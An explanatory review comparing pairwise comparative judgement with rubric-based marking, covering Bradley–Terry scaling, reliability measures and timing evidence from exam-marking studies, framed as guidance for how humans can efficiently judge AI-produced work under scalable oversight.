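# Pairwise comparison and absolute grading for scalable oversight: cost, reliability and adaptive pairing

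## Two ways to grade, and how a scale is computed from comparisons

Absolute grading and pairwise comparison are two ways to judge work that has no answer key, such as essays, design portfolios or written advice. In absolute grading, a judge reads one item at a time and scores it, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria or levels). In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two items and picks the better one, and a statistical model then uses many such choices to place every item on a scale. Education researchers call this second method comparative judgement. Schools and exam boards have tested both methods on pupils' work for about two decades, and people who supervise AI systems now also have to choose between them.

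Their problem is called scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues instead emphasized supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. AI output can therefore be too plentiful or too difficult for people to check. Bodkin and colleagues expect its volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as its model produces it.

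Expert reading also takes a lot of time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI models on professional tasks, asked people from the relevant occupation to compare AI work with a human expert's work on the same task. One comparison took over an hour on average. Each model went through nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work per model. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so using just one expert per task to save time would have been risky. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on remote-work projects, limited its evaluators to 20 minutes for a project and 30 minutes for a comparison of two AI deliverables. Most finished sooner, because the AI work of the time often had glaring errors. *Remote Labor Index* predicts that checking will take longer as the work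 gets better.

Expert hours are fixed while the amount of work to judge is growing, so we need to know which kind of judgement gives the most trustworthy ordering of the work per hour.

### One history answer, graded both ways

*Marking reliability studies 2017* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017), a report for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used both methods to grade the same exam answers. One question, worth 25 marks, gave history students aged about 17 two contrasting sources.

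Under absolute grading, an examiner reads one student's answer to the question and marks it using a mark scheme (the British name for a rubric). The scheme describes several levels of answer, each covering a band of marks. The examiner decides which level fits, then chooses a mark within that band, such as 14 out of 25. The examiner doesn't need to have seen any other answer to do this.

Under comparative judgement, an examiner sees the same answer on a screen beside another student's, reads both, and clicks a button in reply to the prompt "Which is the better response to the question?" The examiner gives no mark, so each judgement records only that one examiner preferred one answer to another. Other examiners then compare the answer with different ones. For this question, 15 examiners made 892 usable judgements on 66 answers. Since every judgement involves two answers, each answer took part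 in about 27. The answer gets a score only after a model has pooled all the judgements.

Both procedures also work for AI output, though the rubrics often look different. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client more. Their rubrics list small criteria instead of describing levels. A piece of work earns points for specific elements of structure, style and substance, and loses points for invented facts or irrelevant material. For the comparisons, a lawyer looked at three versions of the same piece of work and stated a preference within each of the three possible pairs.

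### From choices to a scale

The idea that choices can yield measurements comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published his "law of comparative judgement" in 1927. Thurstone supposed that an object makes a slightly different impression on an observer each time, scattered around some stable value. An observer comparing two objects will therefore sometimes pick the one with the lower value if the values are close, but almost never if they are far apart. Thurstone could work out the distance between two objects from how often observers picked each one, without asking anyone to score them. He used this method to scale things that have no physical measure, such as attitudes.

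Thurstone described the scatter with the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Most current work uses a close relative with simpler algebra, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out in 1952. If item A has quality score *a* and item B has quality score *b*, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a judge prefers A as

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap *a* − *b* enters the formula. The unit of the gap is the logit, and e raised to the gap gives the odds that A wins. Three cases show how it behaves:

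- With a gap of 0, e^0 = 1, the odds are 1 to 1, and A wins half the time.
- With a gap of 0.69, e^0.69 is very nearly 2, the odds are 2 to 1, and A wins two times in three.
- With a gap of 2, e^2 is about 7.4, the odds are 7.4 to 1, and A wins about 88% of the time.

In practice the calculation runs the other way. The wins and losses are on record and the scores are unknown. A computer starts with a guess at every score and uses the formula to work out how many wins each item should have had against the rivals it actually met. Suppose the current scores imply 11.5 wins for our history answer, and it really won 13. Its score is too low, so the computer raises it. The program adjusts all the items in this way, again and again, until expected wins match actual wins everywhere. (An item that won every comparison has no finite score that fits, so the software needs some extra rule to hold it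 in place.)

This also places two items on the same scale when no judge has compared them. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, then A sits 1.39 logits above C, and the model's odds of A beating C are 4 to 1. Comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items, but most pairs can go uncompared. The e-scape trial of 2009, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, collected 357 digital portfolios of design and technology work from 17 schools, which makes 63,546 possible pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) reports that the 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, about one for every nineteen possible pairs.

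The model's scores have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every score leaves every gap, and so every prediction, unchanged. Analysts therefore set the zero by convention. Yang and colleagues, for example, make the scores within each task sum to zero. A score of +0.7 then means that an item is somewhat above the average for its task, but it doesn't show whether those items were any good. The model also assumes that all judges share a single scale of quality. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model cannot represent this cycle and treats it as noise.

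### How much one comparison tells

Some comparisons are nearly worthless. Put a brilliant portfolio beside a dreadful one and any competent judge will pick the brilliant one, so the result was known before the judge began reading. The standard measure of what a comparison adds is its information:

I = p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the first item wins. A line of algebra shows where this peaks. The expression p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². The squared part can never be negative, and it vanishes only when p is exactly 1/2. So information reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two items are equal, and falls away on either side.

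| Gap in logits | Odds | Chance the better item wins | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.22 | 89% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.10 | 42% |

More intuitively, the peak occurs when two items are level because a small change in the quality gap then moves the win chance most. The result is therefore most informative about small differences when the items are close. In the Bradley–Terry model, p(1 − p) is also the slope of the win chance against the gap. When two items are level, widening the gap by a tenth of a logit moves the win chance by 2.5 percentage points. When they are already 2 logits apart, the same change moves it by only about one point.

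Information adds up over comparisons, and the total fixes the standard error, the typical amount by which an item's estimated score misses its true one. Roughly, the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Sixteen comparisons against evenly matched rivals give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5 logits. Against rivals 2 logits away, the same standard error would take about 38 comparisons. (This treats the rivals' own scores as known, which flatters both figures.)

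A saving this large makes careful pairing appealing, but it also makes the judge's task harder, because the two pieces of work are close in quality. After its opening rounds, the e-scape software aimed for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, which gives the stronger piece roughly 2-to-1 odds of winning. Kimbell reports that the judges found these decisions acceptable.

### Reliability and the SSR

Any set of comparisons yields a scale, even if coin tosses decided them, so researchers need to measure how reliable the scale is. Ofqual treats reliability as consistency, meaning that a student would get the same result from a different version of the exam. In comparative judgement, the usual measure is scale separation reliability (SSR), which estimates the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences between items.

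The reasoning is short. An estimated score is the true score plus an error. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance. Nobody can see the true variance, but the model supplies a standard error for every item, and the average of their squares stands in for the error variance. Subtract it and divide:

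SSR = (observed variance − mean squared standard error) / observed variance

In the e-scape trial the portfolios' scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits, so an observed variance of nearly 9. The standard error of a portfolio was about 0.67, which squares to 0.45. The SSR is then (9 − 0.45) / 9, or 0.95. On this reckoning 95% of the variance was real and 5% was error, a very high figure for a school exam. (The trial's software picked its pairs adaptively, a practice that can inflate the SSR.)

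Some papers write the formula differently. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) define the SSR as G²/(1 + G²), where G is the true standard deviation divided by the typical error. They prove that this equals the ratio of true variance to observed variance.

By this formula, the SSR depends on the batch of items as well as on how carefully they are judged. If the standard error stays at 0.67 but the standard deviation of the scores is 1 instead of 3, the SSR drops from 0.95 to 0.55, because the items are closer together even though each score is as precise as before. *Comparative judgement in education research* states the general point that more varied items give more reliable outcomes. Someone ranking the outputs of one AI model on one prompt should expect a lower SSR than someone ranking outputs from very weak and very strong models together, even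 with the same judges working equally hard. The judges also affect the spread, because when they agree with one another, the better items win more of their comparisons and the fitted scores are further apart.

### Reliability is not validity

The English exam board AQA (2019) points out that a test can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what it is meant to measure. If every examiner in the history study had picked the longer answer, their choices would have agreed almost perfectly and the SSR would have been close to 1, but the scale would have measured length. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that when human or machine judges of AI output agree closely, they may only have converged on surface cues that are loosely related to quality.

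Reliability still matters because it limits how closely a scale can correlate with any other measure, however well the judges understood what to look for. In classical test theory, a scale's correlation with a perfectly reliable measure of the same ability cannot exceed the square root of the scale's reliability. At a reliability of 0.72, the maximum correlation is 0.85.

### Why reliability figures from different methods do not line up

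Comparison looks far better than ordinary marking if we go by their reported reliabilities. In a study by Holmes and colleagues, comparisons gave SSRs of 0.87 or 0.88 on all three history questions. When examiners marked answers to the same questions in the ordinary way, the average correlation between two examiners was between 0.52 and 0.54.

But the two numbers are based on different amounts of work. The marker correlation is for a single examiner's single reading of each answer, while the SSR is for a scale that pools 23 to 27 comparisons per answer from a dozen or more examiners. The standard Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k markers as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two markers. With r = 0.52, the figure for the 25-mark question, and k = 7, the result is 0.88. On this rough estimate, the average of seven ordinary marks would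 be as reliable as the comparison scale appeared to be. The gap between 0.88 and 0.52 therefore largely reflects pooling and is very little evidence about whether comparing is more reliable than marking.

To measure split-half reliability, an analyst divides the judges into two groups at random, fits a separate scale to each group's choices, and correlates the two scales. Its advantage is that it checks one set of people against another, whereas the SSR relies on standard errors from the fitted model. But each half contains only half the judgements, so the result describes a smaller exercise than the one that took place. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list the SSR and split-half reliability as the two estimates in widespread use. The two are often close, but across 27 datasets, Verhavert and colleagues found that the SSR of a whole exercise could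 plausibly lie anywhere from 0.1 below its split-half correlation to 0.4 above it, and a difference of 0.4 is enough to make a poor scale look respectable.

Marks and logits are also in different units. Marks are whole numbers from zero to a maximum, while logits have no upper or lower limit. Partly because reliability coefficients depend on the scale used for the scores, Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, instead used what they call predictive value, the correlation between a method's scores and some other measure of the same students' ability. They took 150 English essays from an exam taken at 16 and compared the scores from each method with the same pupils' results in other English assessments. They used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores and so are unaffected by whether the scores are in marks or logits.

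Two groups of examiners compared those 150 essays, one using adaptively chosen pairs and the other random pairs. The adaptive scale had an SSR of 0.97 and the random scale 0.72. Yet the adaptive scale predicted the pupils' other English results less well on both outside measures. If the extra reliability had been real, the adaptive scale should have predicted those results at least slightly better than the random one.

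Holmes and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their history answers, using each student's mark on a second history paper. Averaged over the three questions, the scale from comparisons and the average of the examiners' ordinary marks both correlated 0.56 with that mark, although their reliability figures had differed greatly.

Even excellent grading will correlate with an outside measure at well below 1, because the measure contains error too and never tests quite the same skill. A correlation of 0.56 therefore means little until another method has been tested against the same measure on the same items. AI output is harder to check this way because there is often no outside measure to use. Case outcomes are a poor measure of legal briefs because, as Yang and colleagues observe, the facts and the law can decide a case whatever the quality of the brief. Yang and colleagues instead prompted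 one AI model to write at three levels of quality and checked how well each grading method recovered the intended order. This test depends on whether the three levels really differ in the quality that lawyers care about.

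## What a comparison removes and what it throws away

Two examiners, Khan and Lee, are marking history answers out of 25. They agree about which answers are good, but Khan gives every answer 4 marks fewer than Lee would. Assessment researchers call this a difference in severity. Suppose answer A is worth 15 by Lee's standard and answer B is worth 13. The result then depends on who reads what:

| Who reads what | Mark for A | Mark for B | Order |
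|---|---|---|---|
| Khan marks A, Lee marks B | 11 | 13 | Wrong |
| Lee marks A, Khan marks B | 15 | 9 | Right |
| Khan reads both | 11 | 9 | Right |
| Lee reads both | 15 | 13 | Right |

When the same examiner reads both answers, Khan's 4 marks come off both or neither, so they cancel in the difference: (15 − 4) − (13 − 4) = 2. If we only ask that examiner which answer is better, severity cannot affect the reply. Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, used this cancellation to argue for replacing marks with comparisons in public exams. Some examiners also avoid the top and bottom of the mark range, and Holmes and colleagues note that comparison removes this problem too. Such an examiner narrows the gaps between answers but keeps their order, and a choice between two answers depends only on the order.

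Comparison does not cancel out disagreements about what counts as good. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) describes a study in which students and teachers judged work on a chemistry experiment. The students prioritised factual recall, while the teachers prioritised scientific explanation. Both groups produced reliable scales (0.89 and 0.87), so the reliability figures did not reveal this difference.

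### What a choice loses

An examiner who says only that A is better gives the same answer whether the scores are 15 and 13 or 24 and 3. The Bradley–Terry model can recover some information about the size of the gap from repeated comparisons, but this takes many judgements and works badly for wide gaps, because A could win ten times out of ten whether the gap is 4 logits or 8.

We can estimate the loss with a simple model. Suppose an examiner's impression of an answer equals its true quality, minus the examiner's severity, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The examiner picks the answer that made the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has an error variance of 2σ², but we learn only its sign from the choice. For two closely matched answers, the sign keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the true gap, so the effective error variance rises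 from 2σ² to πσ². The loss is greater when the answers are far apart in quality.

Differences in severity between examiners can make this loss worth accepting. If two examiners mark one answer each, and their severity has variance τ², the difference between their marks has an error variance of 2σ² + 2τ². Having one examiner compare both answers takes the same two readings and is better if πσ² is smaller than this, which requires τ² to exceed about 0.57σ². For example, if an examiner's own marks vary at random with a standard deviation of 3 marks, comparison is better when severity has a standard deviation above about 2.3 marks.

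But we could also ask one examiner to mark both answers. Severity cancels here too, and the marks preserve the size of the gap, so the error variance is only 2σ². Comparing can beat this only if people's error variance when comparing is below about 64% of their error variance when marking, or if comparing is so much quicker that they can make more judgements.

Marks from different examiners can help identify the better item even when the examiners' severity is unknown. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove this for an extreme case in which each of two reviewers scores one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer may distort the scale in any way that keeps better items above worse ones. If one assignment puts the two items in the wrong order, the other always puts them in the right order with a bigger gap. In the table above, the marks are 2 apart when the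 order is wrong and 6 apart when it is right. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises with the gap. One version of their rule would pick A, the better item, 17% of the time from the misleading marks and 93% of the time from the others, or 55% on average. Rankings alone would give 50%, because neither reviewer has ranked anything. The gain here is small, and Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd tasks, in which people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

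### When comparing repays the loss

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, worked out the condition for a whole set of items. Suppose judges make *n* judgements of *d* items. If they score every item equally often, and one score has an error with standard deviation σ_c, the mean squared error per item is

σ_c² × d/n

If they instead compare every pair equally often, and one comparison has an error with standard deviation σ_o, the best achievable worst-case error lies between

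0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n  and  (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ is again p(1 − p), but p is now the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, so κ shrinks as the range of quality widens relative to the noise.

The factor d/n appears in every expression, so collecting more judgements does not change which method is better. Comparing is better if its noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, but the constants are too loose to give a usable threshold. Even with κ at its maximum of 0.25, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparing only when the variance of the noise in scores is over 80 times the variance in comparisons. It guarantees an advantage for scoring only when that ratio is below 1 in 5,000. Almost every real task will fall in between. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then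 choosing.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether comparing is less noisy than giving numbers. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, with 100 people per task, each randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. If people compared things by silently scoring each one and subtracting, direct comparisons should have been no more accurate than these converted ones.

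| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, converted scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
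| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks and took less time. Severity cannot explain this, because each converted comparison used two numbers from the same person. But the size of the advantage varied a lot. It was largest for city distances, perhaps because few people have a good feel for hundreds of miles. Taglines and search results are the closest to judging the quality of written work, and there the advantage was only 2 and 5 percentage points. (These two tasks have no right answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between people.)

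Shah and colleagues then pooled the answers of five people at a time to estimate the actual quantities. For city distances, comparing roughly halved the squared error, from 0.33 to 0.17. For spelling mistakes, the error was nearly the same, at 0.350 for scoring and 0.358 for comparing. Comparing still ranked the paragraphs more accurately, so the choice also depends on whether we need the quantities themselves or only a ranking.

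### Comparisons built out of marks

Benton and Gallacher made the same kind of conversion with their 150 English essays of about 500 words each, from a GCSE, the exam taken at 16. The adaptive exercise used 18 examiners and averaged 14.4 comparisons per essay, and the random one used 16 and averaged 13.4. Another 17 examiners, who had never marked this exam paper, each marked all 150 essays out of 40. The paper's Principal Examiner, who leads the marking, also marked them all.

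Benton and Gallacher built a "pseudo-comparison" for each pair in the random exercise. If a judge had compared essays 131 and 20, for example, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 markers had given those essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner, breaking ties at random. They matched each judge to the same marker throughout, then fitted the statistical model as usual. The pseudo-comparisons therefore involved the same pairs and the same number of judgements as the real ones, but nobody had looked at two essays side by side.

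The table shows how well each set of scores predicts pupils' results on a piece of English Language work done in school (128 pupils) and on the whole English Literature GCSE (121 pupils).

| Scoring method | Examiner minutes per essay | English Language | English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive comparisons | 25.2 | 0.512 | 0.578 |
| Random comparisons | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Pseudo-comparisons | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
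| One mark | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, rescaled | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Mean of two marks | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Mean of two marks, rescaled | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Mean of 17 marks | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |
| Principal Examiner | Unknown | 0.608 | 0.692 |

The pseudo-comparisons did about as well as the real ones, slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. Benton and Gallacher conclude that putting two essays side by side does not in itself help people judge them. They think comparative judgement works because it combines many judgements, a simple task and a statistical model, and that marking could include all three.

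For the rescaled rows, Benton and Gallacher subtracted each examiner's average from that examiner's marks and divided the result by the standard deviation of those marks. This removes differences in severity and in how widely examiners spread their marks. Rescaling closed the whole gap between single marking and adaptive comparison, and a third to a half of the gap between single marking and random comparison.

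They also checked whether judges reward the same things under both methods. Scores from random comparisons correlated 0.80 with the mean of the 17 marks, close to the maximum of 0.85 that the comparisons' reliability of 0.72 would allow. Essay length had much the same relationship with scores under every method, so quick comparisons did not seem to make judges favour longer essays. Very short essays did badly, and very long ones did no better than those of average length. The judges were all experienced markers of the exam paper, and less expert judges might not have agreed so well with the mark scheme.

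The time figures are rougher. Software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes per comparison, or 1.75 minutes per essay. Examiners reported their marking times in a questionnaire, choosing a broad band, such as 11–20 minutes, for this essay and a shorter question together. Benton and Gallacher estimated 11 minutes for both, including about 7 for the essay. Dividing the 11 minutes in proportion to the available marks would give about 8. On these figures, random comparison took as long as triple marking but predicted about as well as double marking.

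### How far the conclusion holds

With around 125 pupils, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The difference between two methods is somewhat less uncertain because both scored the same essays, but Benton and Gallacher could still easily have missed a modest advantage for real comparisons.

Benton and Gallacher also held the number of judgements constant but not the time. A real comparison took 3.5 minutes, whereas the two marks behind a pseudo-comparison took about 14, and the resulting choices were of similar quality. This favours comparing, although the examiners who compared, unlike the markers, already knew the paper. They accept that the simplicity of the task may be what makes it practical to collect so many judgements. Benton and Gallacher did not test simplicity separately, but they suggest doing so by asking examiners for a quick intuitive score from 1 to 10 and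 then correcting statistically for each examiner's severity.

I think comparing did not come out far ahead mainly because each choice loses information. The pseudo-comparisons used about 13 marks per essay, yet they predicted no better than the mean of two rescaled marks. Our simple model predicts a large loss. One comparison against a closely matched rival of known quality gives about a third as much information about an essay as one severity-free mark, so 13.4 comparisons are worth at most about four marks. In the random exercise they were worth even less, because the rivals' quality was uncertain and many pairs were badly matched. Each marker had in effect ordered all 11,175 possible pairs of essays, but the pseudo-comparisons used only about 63 of those pairs per marker.

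Faster comparisons would help, but there is a limit, because the examiners were already getting through about 1,000 words in 3.5 minutes, close to a good reader's normal on-screen speed.

In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones (2025) reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of modelled ones, and found that reliability and validity fell in only about a fifth of cases. The statistical model therefore seems to matter less for comparisons than Benton and Gallacher's account suggests. That makes sense if the model improves marks mainly by removing severity, which comparisons already remove.

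Rescaling also needs plenty of data. Each of the 17 markers had marked all 150 essays, so their averages were a good guide to their severity. If each judge instead graded only four items, and marks had a standard deviation of 6, a judge's average would typically be 3 marks too high or too low just because of which items the judge received. Correcting for that average could add more error than it removes. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful". Comparisons remove severity without having to estimate it, so the case for them is stronger when many judges each see only a few items. When a few judges each grade a large batch, rescaled marks can also remove severity, and they keep the size of the gaps between items.

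All of this rests heavily on one set of English essays. Holmes and colleagues have also tested comparison against marking, as have Walland and Benton (2026) in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*.

### Do people judge relatively by nature?

Pollitt's case for comparing goes beyond severity and draws on the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote in 2004 that "there is no absolute judgment" and that every judgement compares one thing with another. On this view, an examiner who matches an essay to a grade description is comparing it with other essays, remembered or imagined. Different examiners will have different essays in mind, which may not be typical of the grade. Pollitt also cites Laming's finding that people can reliably distinguish only about five categories when they rate things this way. If examiners are comparing anyway, he argues, we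 should give them two real pieces of work to compare.

Kelly and colleagues reply that advocates usually quote only half of Laming's claim. Laming added that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal", and much of his book is about how unreliable human judgement is. He concluded that exams should stick to questions that can be marked objectively, which does not support comparing essays. Thurstone's evidence also applies poorly to essays, because his judges compared things they could take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples. With two long essays, a judge has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the internal standard that comparing was supposed to replace. Jones and Inglis (2023) responded in *The validity of comparative judgement* by summarising a decade of research findings on validity and reliability. Such findings can show that the method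 works without showing that Laming's psychology explains why.

Laming's claim may help explain Benton and Gallacher's result. If marking is already a form of comparison, an examiner partway through 150 essays has many recent ones to compare with the next, so putting a second essay on the screen would add little.

Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?*, tested absolute grading and paired comparison on the same exam scripts. Senior examiners who had helped to set the grade boundaries saw pairs of History and Physics scripts with the marks removed. They graded both scripts in each pair and said which was better. In History, 38.7% of the grades matched the official ones, while 66.1% of the choices matched the order of the original marks. In Physics, the figures were 24.9% and 77.8%. One Physics examiner got only 6.1% of the grades right but 86.7%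 of the pairs, as we would expect from someone who can tell which script is better but whose grading standard is far from the official one.

These percentages exaggerate the advantage of comparing. As Gill and Bramley point out, the examiners chose between six grades but only two scripts, so pure guessing would get about 17% of grades and 50% of pairs right. The scripts were all worth an A, B or C, but the examiners did not know this, so some may have given lower grades because they expected a wider range. The study is good evidence that people can order work well while getting its level wrong, but weaker evidence that they order it better by comparing than by scoring, because Gill and Bramley did not check how well each examiner's own grades ordered the pairs.

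If a score is a comparison with an internal standard, one statistical model can combine scores and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat each rating as a comparison with a fictional item whose quality the model estimates. They report that most published studies favour comparisons and that the only exception they know of is Wang and Shah, though Benton and Gallacher's results on efficiency are arguably another. In their simulations with a fixed budget, a mixture could beat either method alone when getting the top items right mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. Rating every item takes little effort, but the best items tend to bunch together at the top of the rating scale, and comparisons can separate them.

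## Comparison against rubric marking for the same judge time

One comparison gives less information about an item than one mark does, so comparison can only be the better use of judge time if judges can make several comparisons in the time that a mark takes. Several research teams have timed both methods, and their results are easiest to compare as judge minutes per item. A comparison covers two items, so half of its time counts towards each. If a comparison takes 4 minutes and every item appears in ten of them, judging takes 20 minutes per item. If three markers each spend 5 minutes on an item, marking takes 15 minutes per item.

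### History answers

In Ofqual's trial, Holmes and colleagues had 12 to 15 examiners compare 60 answers to each of three history questions. Six to eight examiners had marked the same answers in an earlier study. To test how few comparisons would be enough, they drew random subsets of the 705 comparisons for the 12-mark question, refitted the model to each subset, and correlated the resulting scores with the students' marks on a second history paper. They did the same with random groups of markers.

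One marker's scores had a predictive value of 0.47, and the average of two markers' scores had 0.54. Comparisons reached 0.48 when each answer appeared in an average of 4.2 comparisons, and 0.55 when it appeared in 5.0. Each comparison took about five minutes and covered two answers, so judging took 10.5 and 12.5 minutes per answer. Holmes and colleagues report that marking takes up to 15 minutes per answer, or 30 with two markers. On these figures, for similar predictive value, comparing takes about as long as single marking and less than half as long as double marking.

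The advantage over double marking is doubtful, because nobody timed the marking. Holmes and colleagues inferred the marking time from a third method, in which each examiner ranked all 60 answers by quality and later reported how long this had taken. The reported times ranged from 4 to 40 hours, with a mean of 14.6, or about 15 minutes per answer. This probably overestimates the time needed to mark a 12-mark answer, because ranking requires examiners to keep going back to answers they have already placed, while marking does not. Five comparisons take less time than two marks only if each mark takes more than about 6 minutes.

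The number of comparisons needed to break even is also uncertain. The two break-even points are at roughly 130 and 155 comparisons in total, and the statistical model began to fail below about 150. Going from 4.2 comparisons per answer to 5.0 adds only a fifth more data, yet it appears to be worth as much as a second marker. That jump probably has more to do with the model being close to failing than with the value of the extra comparisons. Holmes and colleagues recommend collecting a fair number of additional comparisons for safety, which would reduce the time saved.

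The study worked out the break-even points in detail for only one question. With all the data included, comparisons predicted slightly better than the pooled marks on that question (0.66 against 0.62) but worse on the 25-mark question (0.53 against 0.61). With 60 answers per question, each of these correlations is uncertain by about 0.1, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method predicts better.

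### Marking by level only

Walland and Benton also tested a quicker kind of marking. They used essays from the GCSE English Language exam. Under the ordinary mark scheme, examiners place an essay's content and organisation in one of six levels and its technical accuracy in one of four. Each level spans four marks, so an examiner who has chosen a level must still choose a mark within it, and the total is out of 40.

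Walland and Benton's levels-only rubric keeps the descriptions of the levels and drops the marks within them. The levels are added, so an essay at level 5 for content and level 3 for accuracy scores 8 out of 10. Senior examiners had told them that choosing the exact mark within a level was difficult and slow.

Recording only the level loses little precision. If the four marks in a level are about equally common, replacing each with the middle of its level adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.6 marks out of 40 across the two scales. The examiners' own inconsistency was much larger, since one examiner's levels-only score had a random error of about one point out of ten, or four marks out of 40, apart from differences in severity. Most of the fine distinctions that examiners spend time on are therefore smaller than the random error in their judgement.

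The trial used 450 essays in three sets of 150 with matching mark distributions. Fifteen examiners compared random pairs from the first set, which gave about 19 usable comparisons per essay after Walland and Benton dropped one erratic examiner. Ten of the examiners marked the second set with the levels-only rubric, and each essay received five scores. For the third set, the examiners ranked essays in packs of ten. Walland and Benton then removed judgements at random to find out how smaller exercises would have performed.

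The detailed marks came from the real 2019 exam, in which one examiner marked each essay. To estimate how long this took, Walland and Benton compared marking times for exam papers with and without an answer to the essay question. Across 5,431 papers, an essay added 8.9 minutes to the marking time. They measured predictive value as the correlation with each student's mark on a similar essay in another exam.

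Three levels-only markers took 157 hours per 1,000 essays and reached a predictive value of 0.71. Ten comparisons per essay also reached 0.71 but took 304 hours. Single detailed marking took 149 hours and reached only 0.60 to 0.64, depending on the set of essays.

In the time that one detailed mark took, examiners could have made about five comparisons per essay, with much the same predictive value. The Ofqual trial found a similar break-even point for single marking. Walland and Benton's new finding is that a simpler rubric with several markers can beat both comparison and single detailed marking.

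The reliability figure is also higher for levels-only marking, at 0.84 for three markers against 0.75 for ten comparisons, but the two were calculated differently. Walland and Benton got the 0.75 by dividing the observed variance by the sum of the observed and error variances, because this came closer to the true reliability in simulations where they knew the real scores. The usual SSR for the same data was 0.66. With few comparisons per item, the estimated error variance can exceed the observed variance and make the SSR negative, which is impossible for a share of variance. At four comparisons per essay, the SSR was −0.62.

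The study used different essays for each method because examiners work faster on essays they have already read. The sets for comparing and for levels-only marking seem to have been well matched, because the original exam marks predicted about equally well in both (0.64 and 0.63). But separate sets make differences between the methods harder to detect. With 150 essays in each, two predictive values near 0.7 would have to differ by about 0.12 for the difference to be statistically significant. One method could well predict somewhat better than the other at these settings, but the difference in time is much more certain.

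Using a mark as the outcome might also favour marking over comparing. Walland and Benton report that when examiners in a follow-up study scored the outcome essays by comparison instead, the predictive value of comparing did not change.

The examiners' experience probably matters more. All of them had marked this exam in each of the previous three years, and the levels-only rubric reuses descriptions they already knew. They were also similarly strict, with severity accounting for only 3% of the variance in single levels-only scores and other disagreement for 34%. The main statistical advantage of comparing is that it removes differences in severity, which were small here. Under the simple model in the previous section, replacing two examiners' marks with one examiner's comparison is worthwhile only if the variance from severity is over half the variance from random error. In this trial it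 was about a tenth.

### Trials that measured only reliability

The most one-sided result comes from a small trial in which six raters assessed the same 12 texts both with a rubric and by comparison. For the same amount of rating time, inter-rater reliability was 0.30 with the rubric and 0.84 with comparisons.

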